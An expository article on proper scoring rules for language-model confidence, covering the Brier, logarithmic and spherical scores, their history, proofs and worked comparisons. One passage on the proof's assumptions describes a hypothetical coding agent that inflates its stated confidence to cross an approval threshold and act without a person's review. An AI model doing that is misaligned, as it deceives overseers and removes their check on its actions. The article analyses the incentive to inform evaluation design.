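# Proper scoring rules for language-model confidence: the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

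## What is scored: an answer, a confidence and an outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, for example, the formula computes a score from that forecast and whether it rained. The rule is *proper* if no report gets a better score on average than the probability the forecaster believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gets a worse score on average. Such rules began in meteorology in the 1950s. Economists and psychologists adopted them to find out what people really think, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants. Researchers also apply them to language models.

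Confidence is useful because language models make mistakes, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one shows lower confidence on its wrong answers, its users know which 10% to check, while users of the other have to check everything or nothing. Confidence matters more when a program acts on the answer and no person reads it, because a confident error then goes straight into the next step.

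### Where the three items come from

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These two steps repeat until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. For example, a two-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different replies.

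These are probabilities of specific wordings, not of the answers they express. A model could divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so that neither wording's probability reflects its full confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and its answer is "Canberra". The confidence is a number from 0 to 1, say 0.8, offered as the probability that this answer is correct. A grader (a person, a program that compares the answer with a stored solution, or another model) then decides whether the answer is right, and the outcome is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The scoring rule uses only the confidence and the outcome, so it works the same whether or not anything inside the model deserves to be called a belief.

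A weather forecaster has no influence on the rain, but a language model chooses its answer and then forecasts whether that answer is correct. If it chose a different answer, it would be forecasting a different event.

The confidence itself can come from three places:

- A stated confidence is one the model writes out in its reply, as in "I am 80% sure"; papers usually call it verbalized confidence.
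- A token probability is the probability the model assigned to a token of its answer, or to all of them multiplied together.
- Sampled agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that mean the same thing.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated confidence, or the reverse, so they want evaluators to specify which signal they tested. They also count behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer as a sign of confidence. Users certainly read it that way, but a hedge contains no number, so it can't be scored until someone assigns one.

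### Calibration and discrimination

"Good confidence" can mean two things, and a model can easily have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers a model gives with confidence 0.7 should be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

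Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
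| 9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right six times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated. Because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help someone decide which answers to check.

Model B has perfect discrimination, since every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who knew to set a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 could reject all four errors. But the model's average confidence is 0.93, so a user who trusted the stated confidences would expect about nine right answers and get six.

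Model C is calibrated at both of its confidence levels, with four of five answers right at 0.8 and two of five right at 0.4. It also discriminates somewhat between right and wrong answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In Model C's column, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Model A gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and Model B gets 1. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, inflating them all by the same amount would not change it. Measures of calibration alone, in turn, do not capture discrimination, and a model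 can do very well on them by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as Model A does.

A proper scoring rule responds to both properties. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Its average over the ten answers is 0.20 for Model C, 0.24 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B. Ten answers are far too few to judge the calibration of a real model.

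### Why counting right answers is not enough

The three models tie at 60% on accuracy, the grade that most benchmarks report. Grading on accuracy alone also gives a test-taker no reason to admit doubt. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) works out this problem for people taking multiple-choice exams.

Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. A student who thinks an option has probability *c* of being right expects *c* points from choosing it and zero from leaving the question blank. The best option always has some chance of being right, so the student should never skip a question. A student who is 99% sure and a student with no idea which of three options is right will both answer. If both are right, they get the same point, so the score doesn't show how confident either of them was.

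Examiners have long tried to fix this by deducting points for wrong answers. The standard correction deducts 1/(*m* − 1) of a point for each error on a question with *m* options. With three options, a pure guess is right a third of the time and loses half a point the other two thirds, so it earns zero on average, the same as a blank. A student who leans even slightly towards one option does better by answering, but has no way to report how slight the leaning is. Massengill and Shuford concluded that none of the established remedies for guessing worked.

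Most language-model benchmarks use the first of these schemes. Citing a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which favours blind guessing. Training models to do well on such benchmarks therefore rewards guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite the paper's suggestion that a confident error should be penalised more than an admission of ignorance.

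To remedy this, Massengill and Shuford favoured asking test-takers to assign a probability to each option instead of just choosing one. If honest probabilities earn the best expected score, each question can yield far more information. Massengill and Shuford thought a tenfold gain was possible. For a language model, the equivalent is to collect a confidence with each answer and score the two together with a proper scoring rule.

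### Where the three rules came from

Scoring rules can be written as rewards to maximize or penalties to minimize. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery used rewards, and most of the more recent literature uses penalties. The choice doesn't affect which report is best, but mixing the two makes it easy to misread a table. From here on, a score is a penalty and lower is better, except where a training reward is explicitly the negative of a score.

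The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a confidence of 0.8 the penalty is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. (Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures when there are only two.)

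I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A confidence of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong, because a wrong answer had been given a probability of only 0.2. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the general idea of a proper rule, in its modern form, to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

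The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the whole list of probabilities, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty is one minus the result. At a confidence of 0.8, the list is 0.8 and 0.2 and its length is about 0.82, so the penalty is 0.03 for a right answer and 0.76 for a wrong one. The score is called spherical because dividing by the length turns every possible report into a point on a circle of radius one, or on a sphere when there are more than two outcomes.

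Waghmare and Ziegel trace this rule to psychology and to Thornton Roby of Tufts University, who presented it at a US Air Force symposium in April 1962. The proceedings, *Predecisional Processes in Decision Making* (1964), edited by Hunt and Zink, contain the formula, written as a payoff, and a short proof that honest reporting maximizes it. Someone else may have written down the same formula earlier. Massengill and Shuford report that Masanao Toda in Japan and van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe independently devised procedures that reward honest probabilities, in publications dated 1961 to 1963.

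*Belief States* (Roby, 1964) describes an early use of the spherical rule, to pay 24 college students in an experiment. An urn held seven chips, of which two, three, four or five were blue, with each number equally likely. An experimenter drew a chip, showed it and put it back, twenty times per run. After every draw, the students divided 12 betting points among the four possibilities. One draw, picked at random and revealed only at the end, decided their pay. Bets of 6, 3, 2 and 1 paid 85, 42, 28 or 14 cents, depending on which possibility was true. Putting all 12 points on one possibility paid a dollar if it was true and nothing otherwise, while an even spread paid 50 cents in every case.

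The students' bets followed the mathematically correct probabilities closely, with a typical correlation of about 0.9, but they tended to be overconfident. In the second run, all 24 students concentrated their bets too heavily on at least half of the draws, while only 9 did so in the fourth run and 11 in the fifth. Roby saw some sign that overconfidence fades with practice, but acknowledged that the drop might be due to luck in the draws.

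Work on language models came much later. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, studies of calibration in models of the present type began in 2020 and 2021 with the probabilities of tokens and whole replies. Papers by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin, Hilton and Evans followed in 2022, and one by Tian and colleagues in 2023. The Lin and Tian papers showed that a model can be asked to state a confidence on almost any task, and that in models trained to follow instructions, the stated number is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in those papers, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems.

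The practice has not spread far beyond specialists. In an illustrative review, not a full survey, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did include some. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already grade each answer as right or wrong, so only the confidence is missing, and collecting it would often take just one more line in the prompt.

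## Why the believed probability earns the lowest expected penalty

A forecaster has to report a confidence before learning the outcome, so the best it can do is choose the report with the lowest penalty on average. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *q* the confidence it reports. As far as the forecaster can tell, the answer will turn out right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected penalty is

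*p* × (penalty for *q* if right) + (1 − *p*) × (penalty for *q* if wrong)

For any believed probability *p*, a proper rule makes the expected penalty as small as possible when the reported probability *q* equals *p*, and a strictly proper rule makes it larger at every other *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, an early version of their 2007 paper, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy.

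### The proof for each rule

The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Multiplying this out gives *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², because the two terms containing *pq*² cancel. Adding and subtracting *p*² turns it into

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't contain *q*, so the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. It is the expected penalty from being unsure, and it ranges from zero for a forecaster who is certain to 0.25 for one who thinks the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The first part is a square, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

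Under the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). An honest forecaster expects −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which information theorists call the entropy of the belief. Subtracting the entropy from the expected penalty leaves the extra cost of reporting *q*:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can't be negative, because ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Substituting *q*/*p* and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) for *x* shows that minus the divergence is at most (*q* − *p*) + ((1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)), which is zero. Equality requires *q* = *p*, so again only the honest report reaches the minimum.

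The proof for the spherical score is geometric. Picture the belief as an arrow from the origin to the point (*p*, 1 − *p*), and the report as an arrow to (*q*, 1 − *q*). The expected penalty is

1 − (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) / √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

The top of the fraction is the dot product of the two arrows, and the bottom is the length of the report's arrow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two arrows is at most the product of their lengths, and equals it only when they point the same way. So the fraction is at most the length of the belief's arrow, and the expected penalty is at least 1 − √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Each arrow's coordinates add up to 1, so arrows that point the same way must be identical, and the expected penalty reaches this minimum only when *q* = *p*.

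Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows the expected penalty for four possible reports. The last column is for absolute error, the distance between confidence and outcome.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.238 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.271 | 0.340 |
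| 1 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the first three columns, the honest report has the lowest penalty. The rules use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. The guarantee applies to the average penalty, and on any single question a report of 0.9 will probably beat the honest 0.7. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 lowers the penalty by 0.08 when the answer is right, which the forecaster expects seven times in ten, and raises it by 0.32 when the answer is wrong. The increases are less frequent but larger, so exaggerating raises the expected penalty by 0.04 per question.

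### Rules that reward a false report

Absolute error, the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, is an intuitive penalty, but it favours extreme reports over honest ones. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1, with an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes an exercise to show that the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

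The same rule often appears as a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score and find it improper "despite its intuitive appeal". With more than two outcomes, total absolute error can even favour probabilities that don't add up to 1. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes someone drawing a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A sensible person gives each colour a probability of 1/3. Whichever ball comes out, that person is off by 2/3 on one colour and by 1/3 on each of the other two, for a total error of 4/3. Someone who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1, despite being certain that no ball will come out.

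In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a recent reward for training language models that is based on the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. They note that this reward isn't proper, so it need not encourage calibrated confidence. How much harm this does probably depends on the smoothing, because expected absolute error is lowest when the confidence equals the median of whatever it is compared with. For a single right-or-wrong outcome, the median is 0 or 1 (unless the chances are exactly even), but for an accuracy averaged over many attempts, it can be close to the true rate.

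Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. The zero-one score gives a penalty of 1 if the outcome the forecaster considered less likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.3 from any report above one half. Reporting 0.7 minimizes the expected penalty, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose 0.7 over them.

Later processing can also remove a proper rule's guarantee. Meteorologists often convert an average score into a *skill score*, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, they cite Murphy's 1973 result that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

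### An arch and its tangent lines

The same kind of graph works for every proper rule for right-or-wrong outcomes, with the belief *p* on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected penalty on the vertical axis. Each possible report has its own straight line, because once the report is fixed, the expected penalty is an average of two fixed numbers, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. For a report of 0.7 under the Brier score, the line falls from 0.49, for a forecaster who is sure the answer is wrong, to 0.09, for one who is sure it is right.

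The height of the lowest line at each belief is the lowest expected penalty available to someone with that belief. For the Brier score, these heights form the curve *p*(1 − *p*), which rises from zero to 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and falls back to zero. A curve formed this way from straight lines is always concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. A rule is proper if the line for each report touches the curve at the belief equal to that report. Each line is then tangent to the curve, because no line passes below it.

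The construction also works in reverse, so it can produce new rules. Start with any smooth arch. To find the penalties for a report *q*, draw the tangent to the arch at *q* and read off its height at the two ends of the graph. The height on the left is the penalty for a wrong answer and the height on the right is the penalty for a right one. The Brier arch, for example, has a height of 0.21 and a slope of −0.4 at 0.7. Following the tangent left to 0 gives 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, and following it right to 1 gives 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09. If *H* is the height of the arch and *H*′ its slope, the penalties are

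*H*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*H*′(*q*) if right, and *H*(*q*) − *qH*′(*q*) if wrong

Using the entropy as the arch produces the logarithmic score, and using 1 − √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) produces the spherical score.

The gap at *p* between the arch and the tangent drawn at *q* is the extra expected penalty for reporting *q* when you believe *p*. For the Brier score, this gap is (*q* − *p*)², as in the algebra. If the arch curves everywhere, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper.

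For the zero-one score, the graph of the lowest expected penalty is a tent with straight sides instead of a curved arch, and its height is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. All reports above one half share the line that runs down the right side of the tent, so they tie. Absolute error has the same tent, but the line for a report of 0.7 runs from 0.7 on the left to 0.3 on the right. At a belief of 0.7, this line is 0.42 high and the tent is only 0.30 high. The rule is improper because the line doesn't touch the tent where the belief equals the report.

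This account of proper rules is usually named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971, although Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy's 1956 paper with a general description for any finite set of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version, and they mention a slightly less general 1966 result for yes-or-no questions by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Because Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, the arch becomes a convex, bowl-shaped curve, and the tangents lie below it.

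### A proper score as an average over decisions

The tangents show which rules are proper, but not why anyone should insist on a proper rule. Absolute error is improper, yet it also measures closeness to the truth. Levinstein, a philosopher, notes that an improper rule puts someone in the odd position of holding one probability while expecting a different one to be more accurate. But he thinks accuracy alone gives little reason to rule out improper measures. He prefers to justify proper rules by starting from the decisions people make with their probabilities.

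In his main example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If she thinks the chance of rain is *p*, she expects to lose 2 − *p* with the umbrella and 4*p* without it, so she should take it when *p* is above 2/5.

She loses at least 1 when it rains, whatever she does, so only the extra loss from a mistake matters. That extra loss is 2 if she carries the umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she is caught in the rain without it. Dividing both by their sum gives 2/5 and 3/5. The same steps work for any choice between two actions that depends on whether something is true. If *t* is the threshold, the extra loss is *t* for acting when the thing is false and 1 − *t* for failing to act when it is true, both multiplied by a factor for how much is at stake.

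Suppose a user relies on each answer from a language model if the model's confidence is above *t* and ignores it otherwise. The penalty is *t* for relying on a wrong answer and 1 − *t* for ignoring a right one. These penalties form a scoring rule for the confidence. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because changing the confidence without crossing *t* leaves the penalty unchanged.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model reports 0.9. A user with a threshold of 0.8 will rely on the answer, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the model had honestly reported 0.7, the user would have ignored the answer, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The exaggeration raises this user's expected loss by 0.10, the distance between the threshold and the true probability. A user with a threshold of 0.95 ignores the answer either way, so their expected loss doesn't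 change.

If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a false report changes the decision of everyone whose threshold lies between the report and the true probability, and makes all of them worse off. Adding up their extra losses between 0.7 and 0.9 gives 0.02, half of the extra Brier penalty of 0.04. The average loss across all users from acting on the model's confidence is also half the Brier score, since it is (1 − *q*)²/2 for a right answer and *q*²/2 for a wrong one.

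Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that, apart from a few technical exceptions, every proper rule is a weighted average of the losses from yes-or-no decisions made at different probability thresholds. The rules differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. A rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight, because any false report then crosses a threshold with some weight. The logarithmic score gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, while the spherical score gives most weight to those near one half.

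### A test that states its threshold

A benchmark can also use a single threshold, *t*, for when the model should answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed changing how existing benchmarks are scored rather than adding new tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements). Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The prompt tells the model the threshold and the penalty. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

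The standard exam correction for guessing is the special case in which the threshold is 1/*m*, the chance that a blind guess among *m* options is right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an equivalent rule that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and abstaining earns *t* points. If *t* is 0.75, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

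Whether a model answers at a single threshold shows only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the rule into a score for a stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the scorer works out what the model would have earned at every threshold *t*, treating it as having answered if *q* is at least *t* and abstained otherwise. Wu and colleagues first rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. This doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

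If the answer is right, the model earns 1 at every threshold up to *q* and 2*t* − 1 at every threshold above it. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, this is *q* + (*q* − *q*²), or 2*q* − *q*². If the answer is wrong, the average is −*q* + (*q* − *q*²), or −*q*². Both results fit one formula for the reward, in which higher is better:

reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

This reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. At a confidence of *q* = 0.8, the reward is 0.96 if the answer is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. The point for being right doesn't depend on *q*, so once the answer is fixed, the best confidence to report is the same as under the Brier score alone.

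An even spread of thresholds leads to the Brier score only when the rule is rescaled to give each threshold the same stakes. Tan and colleagues averaged the original rule, with its penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). With evenly spread thresholds, this gives a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The averaged rule is still strictly proper, but the loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1, much as it does with the logarithmic score. The original penalty also grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so the high thresholds dominate the average.

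### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the reporter wants the lowest expected penalty, but sensible people sometimes want something else. In a forecasting contest where only first place wins a prize, an entrant needs the best score, and a good average may not be enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such prizes push forecasts towards the extremes, even when the contest uses a proper rule.

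The reporter must also be unable to change the outcome. Levinstein explicitly assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on anyone's belief about it, as with a coin toss. This assumption is reasonable for a language model once its answer is fixed. Before the answer is fixed, the model could give an obviously wrong one, report a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score.

Finally, the reporter must have no stake in the reported number beyond its score. Suppose a coding agent may make a change without asking a person if its confidence is at least 0.9, and avoiding the wait benefits it as much as a 0.10 reduction in its Brier penalty. If it believes the change has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 0.9 raises its expected penalty by only 0.04, so it does better by exaggerating. At a belief of 0.5, exaggerating would raise the expected penalty by 0.16, which is more than the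 benefit. Lovén and colleagues prove more generally that an agent rewarded both for accurate confidence and for acting without approval will inflate its confidence whenever the benefit of doing so exceeds the added expected penalty for reaching the threshold.

These assumptions describe a reporter that responds to the score. A model that is only prompted may not, because its weights stay the same however badly it scores, and it often has no information about which rule the evaluator is using. The rule then measures the model's confidence without giving it any incentive. Training on a proper score does create an incentive, but whether the model then reports truthfully has to be tested by experiment.

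Kalai and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that telling a model the scoring rule has some effect. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, every model scored higher when the prompt explained the scoring than when it didn't. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or had reasonable estimates but didn't act on them.

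A proper rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but that belief may be wrong, so an honest report can still be inaccurate. *Proper Scoring Rules* illustrates this with two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict the same long series of events. Both report honestly, but only Alice's belief matches the true probability, so she gets the better score in the long run.

The derivations still hold if *p* is the actual share of right answers instead of a belief, so the score is informative even for a model that has no beliefs. Suppose a model honestly reports 0.9 on every answer in a large set, but only 70% are right. Its average Brier score would be 0.09 if 90% were right, but it is 0.25. Reporting 0.7 every time would have lowered it to 0.21.

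## Choosing between the three rules, and the unlimited logarithmic penalty

The honest report is best under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, so propriety is no reason to pick one over another. They differ in how heavily they penalize a bad report, and this can change which of two models scores better.

### What each rule charges

When an answer is either right or wrong, the penalty depends only on the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. This probability is the model's confidence if the answer is right, and one minus that confidence if it is wrong.

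| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.605 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.908 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier and spherical penalties stop at 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Because the scales differ, the penalties are easier to compare as multiples of the penalty for a wrong answer at 50% confidence. The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer at 100% confidence 4 times as much as one at 50%, and the spherical score penalizes it 3.4 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty at 99% is already 6.6 times the penalty at 50%.

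The bottom rows of the table matter most when choosing a rule. If a model is already 90% confident in a wrong answer, raising its confidence to 100% adds only 0.19 to its Brier penalty and 0.11 to its spherical penalty. But the logarithmic penalty keeps growing, by 2.30 each time the model's probability for the correct answer falls by a factor of ten.

### Which thresholds count

The three rules also give different weights to users' decision thresholds. The weight on a threshold *t* is how sharply the rule's arch bends at that point (minus its second derivative):

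- Brier: 2 at every threshold
- Logarithmic: 1/(*t*(1 − *t*))
- Spherical: (*t*² + (1 − *t*)²)^(−3/2)

| Threshold | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 1,001 | 1.00 |

The Brier and spherical weights both add up to 2 over the whole range, but the spherical score puts 63% of its weight on thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 50% for the Brier score. The logarithmic weights have no finite total. Thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99 have a combined weight of 2.40, those from 0.99 to 0.999 have 2.31, and each further nine in the threshold adds about 2.30. Decisions that require 99.9% confidence therefore have little effect on the Brier score but a large effect on the logarithmic score.

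The weights also determine whether exaggerating confidence is penalized more than understating it. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 90% chance of being right. Reports of 0.99 and 0.81 are equally far from that belief, so each raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0081. Under the logarithmic score, 0.99 adds 0.144 and 0.81 adds 0.031. The spherical score penalizes the understatement slightly more, adding 0.0065 for 0.81 and 0.0046 for 0.99.

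This isn't a general bias against overconfidence, because for a belief of 0.1 the logarithmic score heavily penalises a report of 0.01, which is too low. Tan and colleagues constructed rules that penalise overstating a belief more than understating it by the same amount, whatever the belief. One is the reward, described earlier, that they obtained by averaging over abstention thresholds. Its weight, 1/(1 − *t*), grows without limit as *t* approaches 1 but not as it approaches 0.

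An evaluator who knows which thresholds matter can choose the weights and derive the rule from them. The penalty for a wrong answer is the integral of *t* times the weight at *t*, from 0 to the reported confidence. The penalty for a right answer is the integral of (1 − *t*) times the weight at *t*, from the reported confidence to 1. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used two such rules alongside the three standard ones to train models. One puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and the other concentrates it near one half.

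### Ten answers on which the rules disagree

Suppose two new models, A and B, answer the same ten questions and each get nine right. A's confidence is 0.99 on every answer, and B's is 0.75.

| | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.99 each time) | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.099 |
| Model B (0.75 each time) | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.115 |
| Honest report (0.90 each time) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.094 |

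Model A has the better Brier and spherical scores, while model B has the better logarithmic score. Neither model is well calibrated, since A's confidence is 0.09 too high and B's is 0.15 too low. The Brier score penalizes the square of that error, so A receives the smaller penalty.

A scores better than B on each right answer and worse on the wrong one. To make up for that one error, A needs about twelve right answers under the logarithmic score, seven under the Brier score and six under the spherical score. A has nine, so it scores better than B overall under the Brier and spherical scores but worse under the logarithmic score.

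Users' thresholds also explain this result. People with thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99 rely on answers from A that they should have checked, while people with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.90 ignore answers from B that they should have used. If thresholds are spread evenly, B misleads more people. However, the logarithmic score gives the people A misleads more than twice the total weight of those B misleads.

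Whether the rules rank A and B differently depends on how extreme A's confidence is. If A had reported 0.97, its logarithmic score would have been 0.378, and it would have scored better than B on all three rules. The two bounded rules, Brier and spherical, can also rank the models differently, but only in a narrow range of accuracy. If both models had been right on 86 answers out of 100, A would have had the better spherical score and B the better Brier score.

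### More than two outcomes

On a multiple-choice question, a model can give a probability for every option instead of a single confidence in its favourite. Call these probabilities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *j* be the option that turns out to be right. The penalties are then

- Brier: (1 − *x*ⱼ)² plus the squares of all the other probabilities
- Logarithmic: −ln *x*ⱼ
- Spherical: 1 − *x*ⱼ/√(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)

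All three rules are strictly proper. The Brier penalty here is Brier's original version, which ranges from 0 to 2. Some papers use a different version, so comparing scores across papers requires knowing which one each paper used.

The logarithmic score is *local*: it depends only on *x*ⱼ, the probability given to what happened, and not on how the rest was divided. Suppose a question has four options and two models each give the right one a probability of 0.5. The first puts the other 0.5 on a single wrong option, and the second divides it evenly among the three wrong options. Both get a logarithmic penalty of 0.693, but their Brier penalties are 0.50 and 0.33, and their spherical penalties are 0.29 and 0.13.

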